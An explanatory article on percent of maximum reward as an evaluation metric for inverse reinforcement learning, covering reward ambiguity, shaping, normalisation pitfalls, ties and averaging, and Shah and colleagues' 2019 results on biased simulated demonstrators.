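# Percent of maximum reward as an evaluation metric for inverse reinforcement learning

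## Why judge an inferred reward by the behaviour it produces?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each situation or move, and researchers usually want it so that a machine can pursue the same reward. In one well-known case, described in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), researchers used recorded flights to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

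Percent of maximum reward tests whether reward inference worked. The evaluator plans optimally for the inferred reward, measures what that plan earns under the true reward, and divides by the most any plan could earn. This requires knowing the true reward, so the metric is used in simulations, where the experimenter specifies the reward before generating any behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used it in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* to compare ways of learning from demonstrators with human-like biases. Judging a learned reward by the policy it produces is an older practice, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trace to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

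Judging an inferred reward by the behaviour it produces seems indirect, but comparing its numbers with those of the true reward is a poor test, even when the evaluator has both.

### States, rewards and plans

IRL is usually set in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting over time. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The *state* is the square the robot occupies, and its *actions* are to step left, step right or stay put. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows from each state and action. In this corridor every step succeeds, but in the grids that Shah and colleagues used, a move could fail and send the agent at a right angle to its chosen direction. The *reward function* gives 1 for every time step that ends on square 1, 3 for every time step that ends on square 5, and 0 elsewhere,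 which can be written square by square as (1, 0, 0, 0, 3).

A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. Its *return* is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π; R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and E averages over any randomness in the dynamics and the policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts on square 2. If it steps left and stays there, it collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it walks right, it collects nothing for two steps and 3 at every step after that, for a discounted total of 3 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 24.3. No policy does better, so walking right is the *optimal policy*.

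Planning derives behaviour from a reward, while IRL infers the reward from behaviour. For example, an observer who knows the dynamics sees the robot walk to square 5 and stay there, and has to work out what the reward was. A policy copied without inferring the reward can become useless after a slight change in the dynamics. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) preferred the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line in its introduction to IRL.

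### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The true reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) explains why a robot walks from square 2 to square 5 and stays there, but so do (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0, 3). A reward of zero on every square also explains it, because every policy then earns zero return, which makes them all optimal, including the observed one. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that degenerate solutions like this one always fit the observed behaviour.

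Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which rewards fit. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, collect it in a vector R, and relabel the actions so that a₁ is whatever the demonstrator does in each state. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the return that the demonstrator's policy earns from each state. The inequality therefore means that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states. The all-zero reward satisfies it. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two solutions, so the solutions form a cone.

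Observing more of the same behaviour does not narrow the cone to a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified, as Stuart Russell had observed in 1998. Their method for identifying the reward applies to problems with entropy regularisation, where the agent also gains from keeping its choices random. It requires demonstrations for the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

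An IRL algorithm therefore needs a further rule to pick a reward from the cone. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts existing methods into those that pick a fitting reward arbitrarily, those that guard against the worst fitting reward, and those that average over a prior. Ng and Russell looked for the reward that gives the largest gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty for large ones. The scale of the inferred reward may come only from the cap, so checking it number by number partly tests the choice of cap, about which the behaviour contained no information.

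All of this also assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Without that knowledge, even the exact opposite of the true reward fits the data because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a demonstrator who maximises R* and one who minimises −R* act identically.

### Scaling and shaping

Two kinds of change can alter every value of a reward function without changing which policies are optimal, whatever the environment's dynamics.

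Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The other is *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that this preserves the optimal policies. The reason is visible if one writes out what the extra terms add along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_T:

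[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next subtracts it. The other intermediate terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started.

In the corridor, let the potential of each square be ten times its number. The reward for moving from 2 to 3 is now 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7. Moving from 3 to 4 gives 6, moving from 4 to 5 gives 8, and staying on square 5 gives −2 at every step. Walking right from square 2 still has a higher return than walking left, 4.3 compared with −10, even though the new rewards look like those of someone who dislikes square 5. Both returns have dropped by exactly 20, the potential of the starting square, so the gap between them is still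 14.3. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that work through the 1999 proof, adds that the same drop applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any addition to the reward without the potential form can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the dynamics. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 for each move and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 and a move back loses only 1, so the bicycle gets more reward by circling forever than by reaching the goal. A proper potential would also have subtracted 3 for each move back. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998. Their simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving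 towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

### Squared error misleads in both directions

The L2 distance between two reward functions is an unreliable measure of how well they match, whether it is large or small. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers, and the obvious way to compare such lists.

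The distance between two reward functions doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. In the corridor, the true reward R and its multiple 100R are about 313 apart but rank all policies identically, whereas 0.01R and −0.01R are about 0.06 apart but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that this holds generally. R and cR, for positive c, can be arbitrarily far apart and still order policies identically, while εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close and order them in reverse.

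The same problem occurs with errors less extreme than these. The table lists some rewards that an IRL method might return for the corridor, ordered by their distance from the true reward. For each one, it shows what an optimal planner starting on square 2 would do and earn.

| Inferred reward, by square | L2 distance from true reward | Optimal plan for it | Return under true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
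| (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) | 0 | walk right, stay on 5 | 24.3 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0, 3) | 1 | walk right, stay on 5 | 24.3 |
| (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 3) | 1.5 | step left, stay on 1 | 10 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.2 | anything at all | 0 to 24.3 |
| (−1, 0, 0, 0, −3) | 6.3 | keep off 1 and 5 | 0 |
| (100, 0, 0, 0, 300) | 313 | walk right, stay on 5 | 24.3 |

The reward furthest from the true reward leads to behaviour just as good as the true reward does. The rewards in the second and third rows differ by half a point on one square, and that difference reduces the return by more than half.

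Some distances, such as EPIC and STARC, remove differences due to scaling and shaping before comparing two reward functions, but raw L2 error does not.

### The case for scoring the plan

Judging an inferred reward by its plan rests on three claims, and each can be disputed separately.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls computing an optimal policy the primary application of a learnt reward, and the helicopter work is an example. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) mention another application, preference elicitation, where knowing the reward is itself the goal. Arora and Doshi list systems that infer rewards to predict the routes of taxis or the movements of pedestrians. When the goal is prediction, the return of an optimal plan is secondary.

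An error in the inferred reward does no harm if it changes no decision. In the second row of the table, the inferred reward doubles the worth of square 1. Staying there then seems to be worth 20, which is still less than the 24.3 for walking right, so the robot correctly walks right. Because the metric counts only errors that change behaviour, it can ignore scaling and shaping without having to detect either. This is also its greatest weakness, because here it tests decisions only in this corridor and from this start. If square 5 were walled off, the error in the worth of square 1 would start to matter.

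When an error changes decisions, we can measure the harm by the true return lost. With an inferred reward of 2.5, square 1 seems to be worth 25, so the robot steps left and gets 10 when it could have had 24.3. The loss of 14.3 is in units of the true reward, which in a simulation is defined as everything the demonstrator cares about, including trade-offs.

Arora and Doshi reach much the same conclusion by elimination. They reject comparing rewards directly, because different rewards can share an optimal policy and nearly identical ones can yield quite different behaviour. They also reject comparing the two policies state by state, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task while barely changing the number of states where the policies agree. That leaves the difference in value between the policies under the true reward. Of the three claims, this last one seems the hardest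 to dispute, at least for someone who accepts that the reward is meant to be acted on.

### Why the yardstick is the best achievable return

Arora and Doshi instead define the error as the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one. If the expert is optimal, as classical IRL assumes, this is the same as measuring the loss against the maximum achievable reward.

People make systematic mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student plans well would have to conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Their simulated demonstrators also make systematic mistakes. One discounts the future so unevenly that it takes a small reward on the way to a large one. Another underestimates the chance of slipping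 into a penalty, and a myopic one looks only a short distance ahead and never notices the best square on the grid.

Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor is myopic, with a horizon of two moves, and the true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0, 3). From square 2 it cannot see as far as square 5, so it steps left and stays on square 1 for a return of 10. From square 3 it can see both ends and walks right. An IRL method that assumes the demonstrator plans optimally can explain its behaviour on every square with the reward (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 3). An agent that plans on this inferred reward from square 2 also gets 10 under the true reward, so its score relative to the demonstrator would be perfect, even though 10 is less than half of the best achievable return.

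A method that correctly models the demonstrator's short horizon, and so recovers the true reward, lets the agent do better than it would by imitation. The agent does not share that horizon, so it walks to square 5 and collects 24.3. The conference slides for Shah and colleagues' paper cite a 2015 objection by Paul Christiano that a method that treats the human as merely noisy can do no better than the human, because its model does not capture how the human went wrong. Surpassing the demonstrator is a large part of what a correct reward is for. If returns were scored as a percentage of the demonstrator's, the successful agent would get 243%, and that figure would change with the demonstrator's bias even if the reward and the plan stayed the same. Percent of maximum reward instead divides by the best achievable return, which depends only on the true reward, the dynamics and the starting square,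 so an evaluator can compare results for myopic and overconfident demonstrators on one scale.

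## How is the percentage calculated?

The calculation takes two planning runs and a division. Let π(R) stand for a policy that is optimal for reward R. With R* as the true reward and R̂ as the inferred one, the score is

score = 100 × J(π(R̂); R*) / J(π(R*); R*)

Both returns are measured in true reward. The inferred reward only determines which policy is used in the numerator, so its values don't enter the division.

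Suppose an agent makes a single choice among A, B and C, with true rewards 10, 6 and −10. One IRL method outputs R1, which values them at 10, −10 and 6. A planner using R1 picks A and earns 10 out of a possible 10, so R1 scores 100% even though its values for B and C are badly wrong. A second method outputs R2, with values 8, 9 and −10. R2 is much closer to the true rewards, with an L2 distance of 3.6 compared with 22.6 for R1. But R2 values B slightly above A, so the planner picks B and earns 6, for a score of 60%.

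*Regret* is the best achievable true return minus the true return obtained. It is 0 for R1 and 4 for R2. The score is 100 × (1 − regret / best return), so anyone who knows the best return can convert between regret and the score.

### From a single choice to a full task

For tasks with many steps, the procedure is the same but each stage takes more work:

1. The evaluator picks an environment and a true reward, simulates a demonstrator, and gives the IRL method the behaviour without the reward.
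2. The method outputs R̂.
3. A planner finds an optimal policy for R̂.
4. The evaluator works out what that policy earns under R*.
5. The planner runs again, this time on R*, to find the best achievable return, and the evaluator divides.
6. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks and averages the results.

In a small environment, planning and scoring can both be exact to within rounding. A standard planning method is value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value V(s) of every state and repeatedly applies

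V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

until the values stop changing. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The optimal policy takes the maximising action in each state. To score a policy that is already fixed, the evaluator drops the maximum, which leaves a set of linear equations to solve.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the gridworld benchmark that Shah and colleagues built in 2019. Each task is a grid with 14 × 14 squares inside its outer wall, seven of which have a non-zero reward. The agent starts in the centre and can move in four directions or stay put. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, the dynamics have a noise level of 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.95. Each of the 30 trials had 1,000 tasks with rewards to infer. Changing any of these settings could change the percentage, even if the IRL method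 stayed the same.

### The demonstrator model and the evaluation planner

This procedure uses two different models of planning. In step 2, the IRL method uses the *demonstrator model* to infer the reward from behaviour. The *evaluation planner* is used in steps 3 and 5, only to compute the score.

Shah and colleagues modeled the demonstrator with a value iteration network, a neural network with an approximate form of value iteration built into it. They trained it to plan like a given type of demonstrator, then adjusted the reward by gradient descent until the network's policy matched the observed one. To compute the score, they ran an optimal planner, instead of the network, on the inferred reward.

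Using the demonstrator model both to infer the reward and to plan with it would bring the demonstrator's mistakes into the score. Suppose the demonstrator never notices option A and therefore takes B, which earns 60% as much reward. A method that models this blind spot correctly might recover the true reward exactly. Planning with the same model would still lead to B and a score of 60%, even though the inferred reward is correct. With an optimal planner, the choice would be A and the score would be 100%.

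The separation also exposes errors that the demonstrator model would hide. If a method wrongly models a demonstrator who picks A as someone who minimises reward, it can infer rewards of −10, −6 and 10 for A, B and C. Together, the model and the inferred rewards reproduce the observed choice perfectly, but an optimal planner given the same rewards picks C, and the score is −100%.

When exact planning is infeasible, the evaluator has to train a policy for each reward, so the score partly reflects how well the training went. Schwarzer and colleagues did this for simulated robot arms. They measured how close the arm or the object stayed to the goal, averaged over the whole episode, on a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal itself. On a task of picking up an object and placing it, policies trained on the true reward reached 0.90, and policies trained on rewards inferred from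 reaching gestures alone reached 0.82. The right maximum for comparison is 0.90 rather than 1, because no arm can start at the goal. However, dividing by a trained policy's score can give a percentage above 100% if training on the true reward went badly.

### The percentage depends on where zero is

Adding 10 to each true reward in the example gives 20, 16 and 0. The agent's preferences among A, B and C don't change, and neither do the gaps between their rewards. R2 still leads to B and the regret is still 4, but the score is now 16/20, or 80%.

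Other shifts do stranger things:

| Added to every true reward | True rewards of A, B, C | Score of R2 | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +90 | 100, 96, 80 | 96% | 4 |
| +10 | 20, 16, 0 | 80% | 4 |
| 0 | 10, 6, −10 | 60% | 4 |
| −6 | 4, 0, −16 | 0% | 4 |
| −8 | 2, −2, −18 | −100% | 4 |
| −10 | 0, −4, −20 | undefined | 4 |
| −12 | −2, −6, −22 | 300% | 4 |

If a shift adds k to every return, the score becomes 100 × (J + k)/(J* + k), where J is the plan's return and J* is the best possible return. A large positive k pushes every score towards 100%. In a task that never ends, adding c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, which is 10c at a discount factor of 0.9, so even a small constant can change the score substantially. In the five-square corridor, the plan that steps left from square 2 has a return of 10 out of a possible 24.3, or 41%. Adding 1 to the reward of every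 square raises that to 20 out of 34.3, or 58%.

A negative score means that the plan's return is below zero while the best return is above it. How bad that is depends on what a return of zero represents. In the gridworld benchmark, an agent can stay where it is without losing reward, so if its starting square carries no reward, standing still earns 0. The best return can't be lower than that, and a score of 0% means that the plan did no better than standing still. One stripped-down variant of Shah and colleagues' algorithm averaged −3.9%. Under the rerun's settings, a plan that wandered around without finding a reward would lose 0.01 per move and end up slightly below zero, so a figure like −3.9% need not mean that the method inferred the opposite of the true reward. A plan for that opposite reward would seek out penalties and would probably score much lower.

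The ratio is useless when the best return is negative. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) tested several methods on a sailing task in which every reward is negative because it represents time spent. The expert's return was −11.76. One method matched it, which would be a score of 100%. Another had a return of −16,814, which would score about 143,000% despite being far worse. Dividing the expert's return by the method's instead gives 0.07% and puts the methods in the right order, but the result is no longer a share of the available reward. The paper avoids the problem by reporting the returns themselves.

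### Normalising by the range

Measuring from the worst achievable return removes the dependence on zero:

range-normalised score = 100 × (J − J_worst) / (J_best − J_worst)

A shift adds the same amount to all three returns, so it cancels out. For R2, the score is (6 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 80% with the original rewards and (16 − 0)/(20 − 0) = 80% with the shifted ones. The score always lies between 0% and 100%, and it is undefined only if every policy earns the same return. Finding the worst policy takes one extra planning run, on −R*.

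The drawback is that the score now depends on how bad the worst policy is. Suppose the agent also has an option D, which has a true reward of −990 and is not the best option under R2. The range-normalised score of R2 rises from 80% to 99.6%, although its plan and regret are unchanged. This would be a practical problem in the sailing task, where the true reward puts a weight of −100,000 on sailing into the wind. If the worst policy there earned −1,000,000, the disastrous return of −16,814 would score 98%.

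The plain percentage makes sense when a return of zero has a meaning readers would accept, such as standing still without penalty. When zero is arbitrary, or the best return is close to zero, range normalisation is safer, provided the evaluator also reports the worst return.

### Episodes of different lengths

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the optimal policy unless all episodes last equally long or never end. Arora and Doshi leave out this condition when they write that adding a constant does not change the optimal policy.

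Suppose A ends the episode after one step and gives a reward of 10, while B takes three steps and gives a reward of 2 at each. Without discounting, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, as before. If we add 10 to the reward at every step, A is worth 20 and B is worth 36, so B is now the best choice. The score of R2's plan rises from 60% to 100%, and range normalisation can't undo this because the shift has changed the task. If an IRL method instead adds the 10 per step to its inferred reward while the true reward stays the same, the planner picks B and scores 60%. This is a real loss, because in this task the constant changes which behaviour is optimal under the inferred reward.

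This follows from the potential-shaping sum, which includes constants as a special case. If an episode stops early, the sum's last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), remains, and its size depends on when the episode stopped.

Test suites often mix tasks that end with tasks that don't. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) used two tasks that end (a taxi problem and a frozen lake) and one that doesn't. To handle demonstrations of unequal length, the paper pads the shorter ones with an extra state that the agent can never leave and that gives no reward. This padding would make adding a constant to the reward harmless again only if the extra state received the constant too.

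### Ties

The formula gives a single score only if all policies that are optimal under R̂ earn the same true return, and often they don't. For example, an inferred reward of 9, 9 and −10 makes A and B equally good, so its score is either 100% or 60%, depending on how the planner breaks the tie.

The extreme case is the all-zero reward, which makes every option optimal. In the example, it can score anything from −100% to 100%, depending on how the planner breaks ties. Many planners take the first of the tied actions in a fixed order. If that order is alphabetical, the planner picks A, and the all-zero reward scores 100% even though it contains no information.

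There are several defensible ways to score tied policies. Taking the worst one gives −100% for the all-zero reward and suits cases where a mistake would be dangerous. Choosing at random among tied actions gives an average of (10 + 6 − 10)/3 = 2, or 20%. Taking the best one gives 100%, but this seems hard to justify because whoever uses the reward would need further knowledge to find that policy. The safest option is to report both the lowest and highest scores among the tied policies.

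Near-ties cause the same problem and are easier to miss. Gradient descent rarely leaves two values exactly equal, so the difference between 9.001 and 9.000 is usually numerical noise, yet it determines whether the score is 100% or 60%. Rerunning with different random seeds would show how often the choice flips.

### Start states and averages

Ratia and colleagues define the total value of a policy as its value from each state, weighted by the probability of starting there:

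J(π; R) = Σ P(s₀ = s) V^π(s)

The choice of these probabilities can greatly affect the percentage. In the corridor with true reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 3), an agent planning with the inferred reward that overvalues square 1 at 2.5 acts suboptimally only if it starts near the left end.

| Starting square | True return of the plan | Best true return | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 21.9 | 46% |
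| 2 | 10 | 24.3 | 41% |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

An evaluator who always starts the agent on square 3 would report 100%, and one who always starts it on square 2 would report 41%.

The average over all five squares depends on how it is calculated. The mean of the five percentages is 77%, while dividing the plan's mean return by the mean best return gives 80%. The phrase "percentage of the maximum possible reward" fits either calculation.

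The gap can be much wider across tasks. Suppose R2's 6 out of 10 comes from one task, and in a second task the plan earns 100 out of 100. The mean of the ratios is 80%, while the ratio of the means is 106/110, or 96%, because the second task's best return is ten times as large. Now add a third task where the best return is 0.5 and the plan earns −4.5. The regret is 5, only slightly more than in the first task, but the score is −900%. The mean of the ratios falls to −247%, while the ratio of the means is still 92%. The mean of the ratios weights tasks equally, but a single task with a best return near zero can dominate the result. The ratio of the means avoids this problem but gives more weight to tasks with larger best returns. Normalising each task's return by its range before averaging keeps every task's score between 0% and 100%.

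Any average also depends on which tasks it includes. Ratia and colleagues found in preliminary tests that randomly drawn rewards often produce grids with little structure, where a method only has to locate the goal to do well. So they designed two grids by hand, one with a narrow passage beside a pit and one with paths that the agent has to follow.

### What would a random policy score?

A percentage is hard to judge without knowing what an agent would earn with no information about the reward. Choosing uniformly at random among A, B and C earns 2 on average, or 20%, so the 60% for R2 is well above chance. After the shift by 10, random choice earns an average of 12 out of 20, so R2's score of 80% must be compared with a baseline of 60%.

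Shah and colleagues don't report a score for a random policy, but one of their results is a rough substitute. When they trained the planner and reward together from scratch, with no initial assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal, the score was 2.6% for all twelve types of demonstrator. The identical scores suggest that the inferred rewards contained almost no information about the demonstrator. An uninformative reward therefore seems to score close to zero on these grids, which makes it easier to interpret their percentages without adjusting for a baseline.

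If the random policy's return is known, it can serve as the zero point:

100 × (J − J_random) / (J_best − J_random)

For R2 this is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 50%, with or without the shift. A negative value now means worse than chance. Unlike range normalisation, this scale doesn't require the worst policy, although one terrible option can still lower the random average and so raise every method's score.

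### Related measures

Measures built on the same comparison of returns are older than the 2019 percentage, and most of them report a loss. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the *policy loss* in 2007 as

‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖_p

where V*(R) lists the best achievable value from each state and V^π(R) lists the values that policy π achieves. The norm turns the list of differences into one number. With p = 1 it adds up their absolute values, and with p = ∞ it takes the largest. In the corridor table the differences are 11.9, 14.3, 0, 0 and 0, so the loss is 26.2 with p = 1 and 14.3 with p = ∞. Ramachandran and Amir used p = 1 in their experiments, on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Because this version is a sum over states, a loss of 20 means 2 per state in the smallest environment and 0.02 per state in the largest.

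They also proved that, given a probability distribution over rewards, the optimal policy for the average reward minimises the expected policy loss, whatever the value of p. Suppose the true reward is equally likely to be (10, 6, −10) or (−10, 6, 10). The average is (0, 6, 0), so the planner picks B and loses 4 in either case. Picking A would lose 0 or 20, which is 10 on average. The proof relies on a fixed policy's value being linear in the reward. The result doesn't carry over directly to percentages, because each candidate reward has its own best return. Maximising the expected percentage would require dividing each candidate reward by its best return before averaging.

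*Inverse learning error* is the policy loss of the plan for the inferred reward. Snoswell and colleagues, who credit the measure to Choi and Kim (2011), write it as

‖v(π(R*)) − v(π(R̂))‖₁

with all values computed under the true reward. They note that it has no general upper limit, since the largest possible error is specific to each environment. An error of 5 may be trivial in one task and the worst possible result in another. Arora and Doshi, who allow any p, point out that the error can be zero even when the two policies differ, as long as both are optimal.

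The third measure is *expected value difference*, which Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced as a score in 2011:

J(true policy; R*) − J(π(R̂); R*)

Levine, Koltun and Popović planned with the best deterministic policy for each inferred reward. Their own method models the demonstrator as acting partly at random, and they considered it unfair to evaluate random policies when some competing methods make no such assumption. On a poster for the same paper, they state that for human driving demonstrations, the first term of the formula came from a stochastic policy under the true reward. Such a policy can earn less than the optimum, so a difference of zero doesn't guarantee an optimal plan.

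Some evaluators divide by the expert's return instead, which gives J(π(R̂); R*) / J(expert; R*). This ratio equals percent of maximum reward if the expert is optimal, and it has the same problem with the zero point.

The measures respond differently when someone rewrites the true reward without changing any preference:

| Measure, applied to R2 | Original rewards | 10 added to each | Each multiplied by 10 |
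| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent of maximum reward | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Regret | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Range-normalised score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Score relative to random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Policy loss, inverse learning error and expected value difference all belong in the regret row here, because the example has only one starting state and the reference policy is optimal. With several states, dividing the sum in the inverse learning error by the number of states gives the regret of an agent that starts in a state chosen uniformly at random. No policy can exceed the best value from any state, so taking absolute values doesn't change the sum. In the corridor, this regret is 26.2/5, or about 5.2. The largest single difference, which p = ∞ gives, cannot be recovered from the average.

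Once the best return is known, regret and percent of maximum reward can be calculated from each other. Of the two normalised scores, one also requires the worst return and the other requires the random policy's return. If an evaluator publishes all four returns (the plan's, the best, the worst and the random policy's), readers can calculate every row of the table.

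## What has the metric shown about learning from biased demonstrators?

An IRL method that makes wrong assumptions about how people plan can infer the wrong goals. Shah and colleagues used percent of maximum reward to test whether a neural network could avoid this by learning from data how the demonstrator plans. On average, this worked better than using either of two standard assumptions about how people plan. But the scores for individual demonstrators suggest that the network gained more from learning how random a demonstrator was than from learning its biases.

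### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues generated their 14 × 14 grids at random, leaving at least half of the squares open and making sure that the agent could reach all seven rewarded squares, some of which could carry penalties. Six kinds of demonstrator planned on these grids, five of them with a bias that the experimenters had built into value iteration:

- The *optimal* demonstrator plans perfectly.
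- The *naive* demonstrator discounts hyperbolically, which makes a delay matter more as it gets closer. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah gave the example of someone who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but takes the single chocolate when day 30 arrives. The naive demonstrator doesn't foresee such reversals.
- The *sophisticated* demonstrator discounts in the same way but foresees the temptation, so it takes a longer and more dangerous route around the smaller reward.
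- The *myopic* demonstrator plans only a few moves ahead.
- The *overconfident* demonstrator overestimates the chance that a move will succeed, so it walks close to penalties.
- The *underconfident* demonstrator underestimates that chance and makes long detours.

Each kind also had a noisy version. The noise-free version always picks an action that it considers best. The noisy version is Boltzmann-rational with respect to its own, possibly distorted, values, so it picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time, but if they are worth 0.2 and 0.1, it does so only 52% of the time.

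The IRL methods received the demonstrator's full policy for each grid, which gives its action or action probabilities on every square. An observer would learn much less from watching a few walks. Each experiment used 8,000 of these policies, and Shah and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

### Learning a demonstrator model or assuming one

All the main methods modeled the demonstrator with the same value iteration network. Gradient descent can either fit the network to the demonstrator's policies while the rewards stay fixed, or fit the rewards while the network stays fixed.

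Algorithm 1 first uses the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids to train the network to plan like the demonstrator. It then freezes the network and infers the rewards on the remaining 1,000 grids.

Algorithm 2 receives no true rewards, so it rules out absurd explanations, such as a demonstrator who is trying to minimise reward, by assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Before using any demonstrations, it simulates 7,000 policies of an optimal agent and trains the network to imitate them. It uses this network to make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations better.

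Filan objected that the strength of this assumption depends on incidental choices, such as how long training lasts and how large its steps are. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner's parameters. Shah agreed that this seemed better and said he had used the first approach that occurred to him.

The two baselines each assume a model of the demonstrator. One trains the network on simulated optimal agents, and the other trains it on simulated Boltzmann-rational agents. Both then freeze the network and infer the rewards. Using the same network for all four methods keeps the comparison fair, but it also makes the baselines perform worse than they could. Shah told Filan that someone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality wouldn't need a learned planner and would get better results without one.

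### Noise explains most of the differences

Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, assuming optimality scored 67.0% and assuming Boltzmann rationality scored 79.7%. Both learning methods did better, with 86.4% for Algorithm 2 and 89.5% for Algorithm 1. These are the scores for each demonstrator, with reported margins of up to 2.9 points either way:

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
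| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| Myopic | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Boltzmann (noisy optimal) | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
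| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal works well for all the noise-free demonstrators, with scores from 82.8% to 88.0%. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, whose only flaw is its randomness, the score drops to 8.5%, close to that of an uninformative reward, which Shah told Filan should be about zero because the rewards are roughly symmetric. The same assumption scores 86.7% on the noisy underconfident demonstrator, even though Shah and colleagues write that it does badly when the demonstrator has any noise.

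Learning the demonstrator's bias barely improved the average result on the six noise-free demonstrators, even though five of them are systematically biased. Assuming optimality averaged 86.6% of maximum reward, the same as Algorithm 1, while Algorithm 2 averaged 87.0%. Shah and colleagues suggest that the optimality assumption is good enough if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square. On the noisy demonstrators, assuming optimality averaged 47.4%, compared with 92.5% for Algorithm 1 and 85.8% for Algorithm 2.

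Algorithm 2 without its last step, which jointly adjusts the network and the rewards, is the same as assuming optimality. That step therefore accounts for the difference between the two columns, which is 0.4 points on the noise-free demonstrators and 38 points on the noisy ones. It seems to have corrected little besides the assumption, built into the network, that demonstrators never act randomly.

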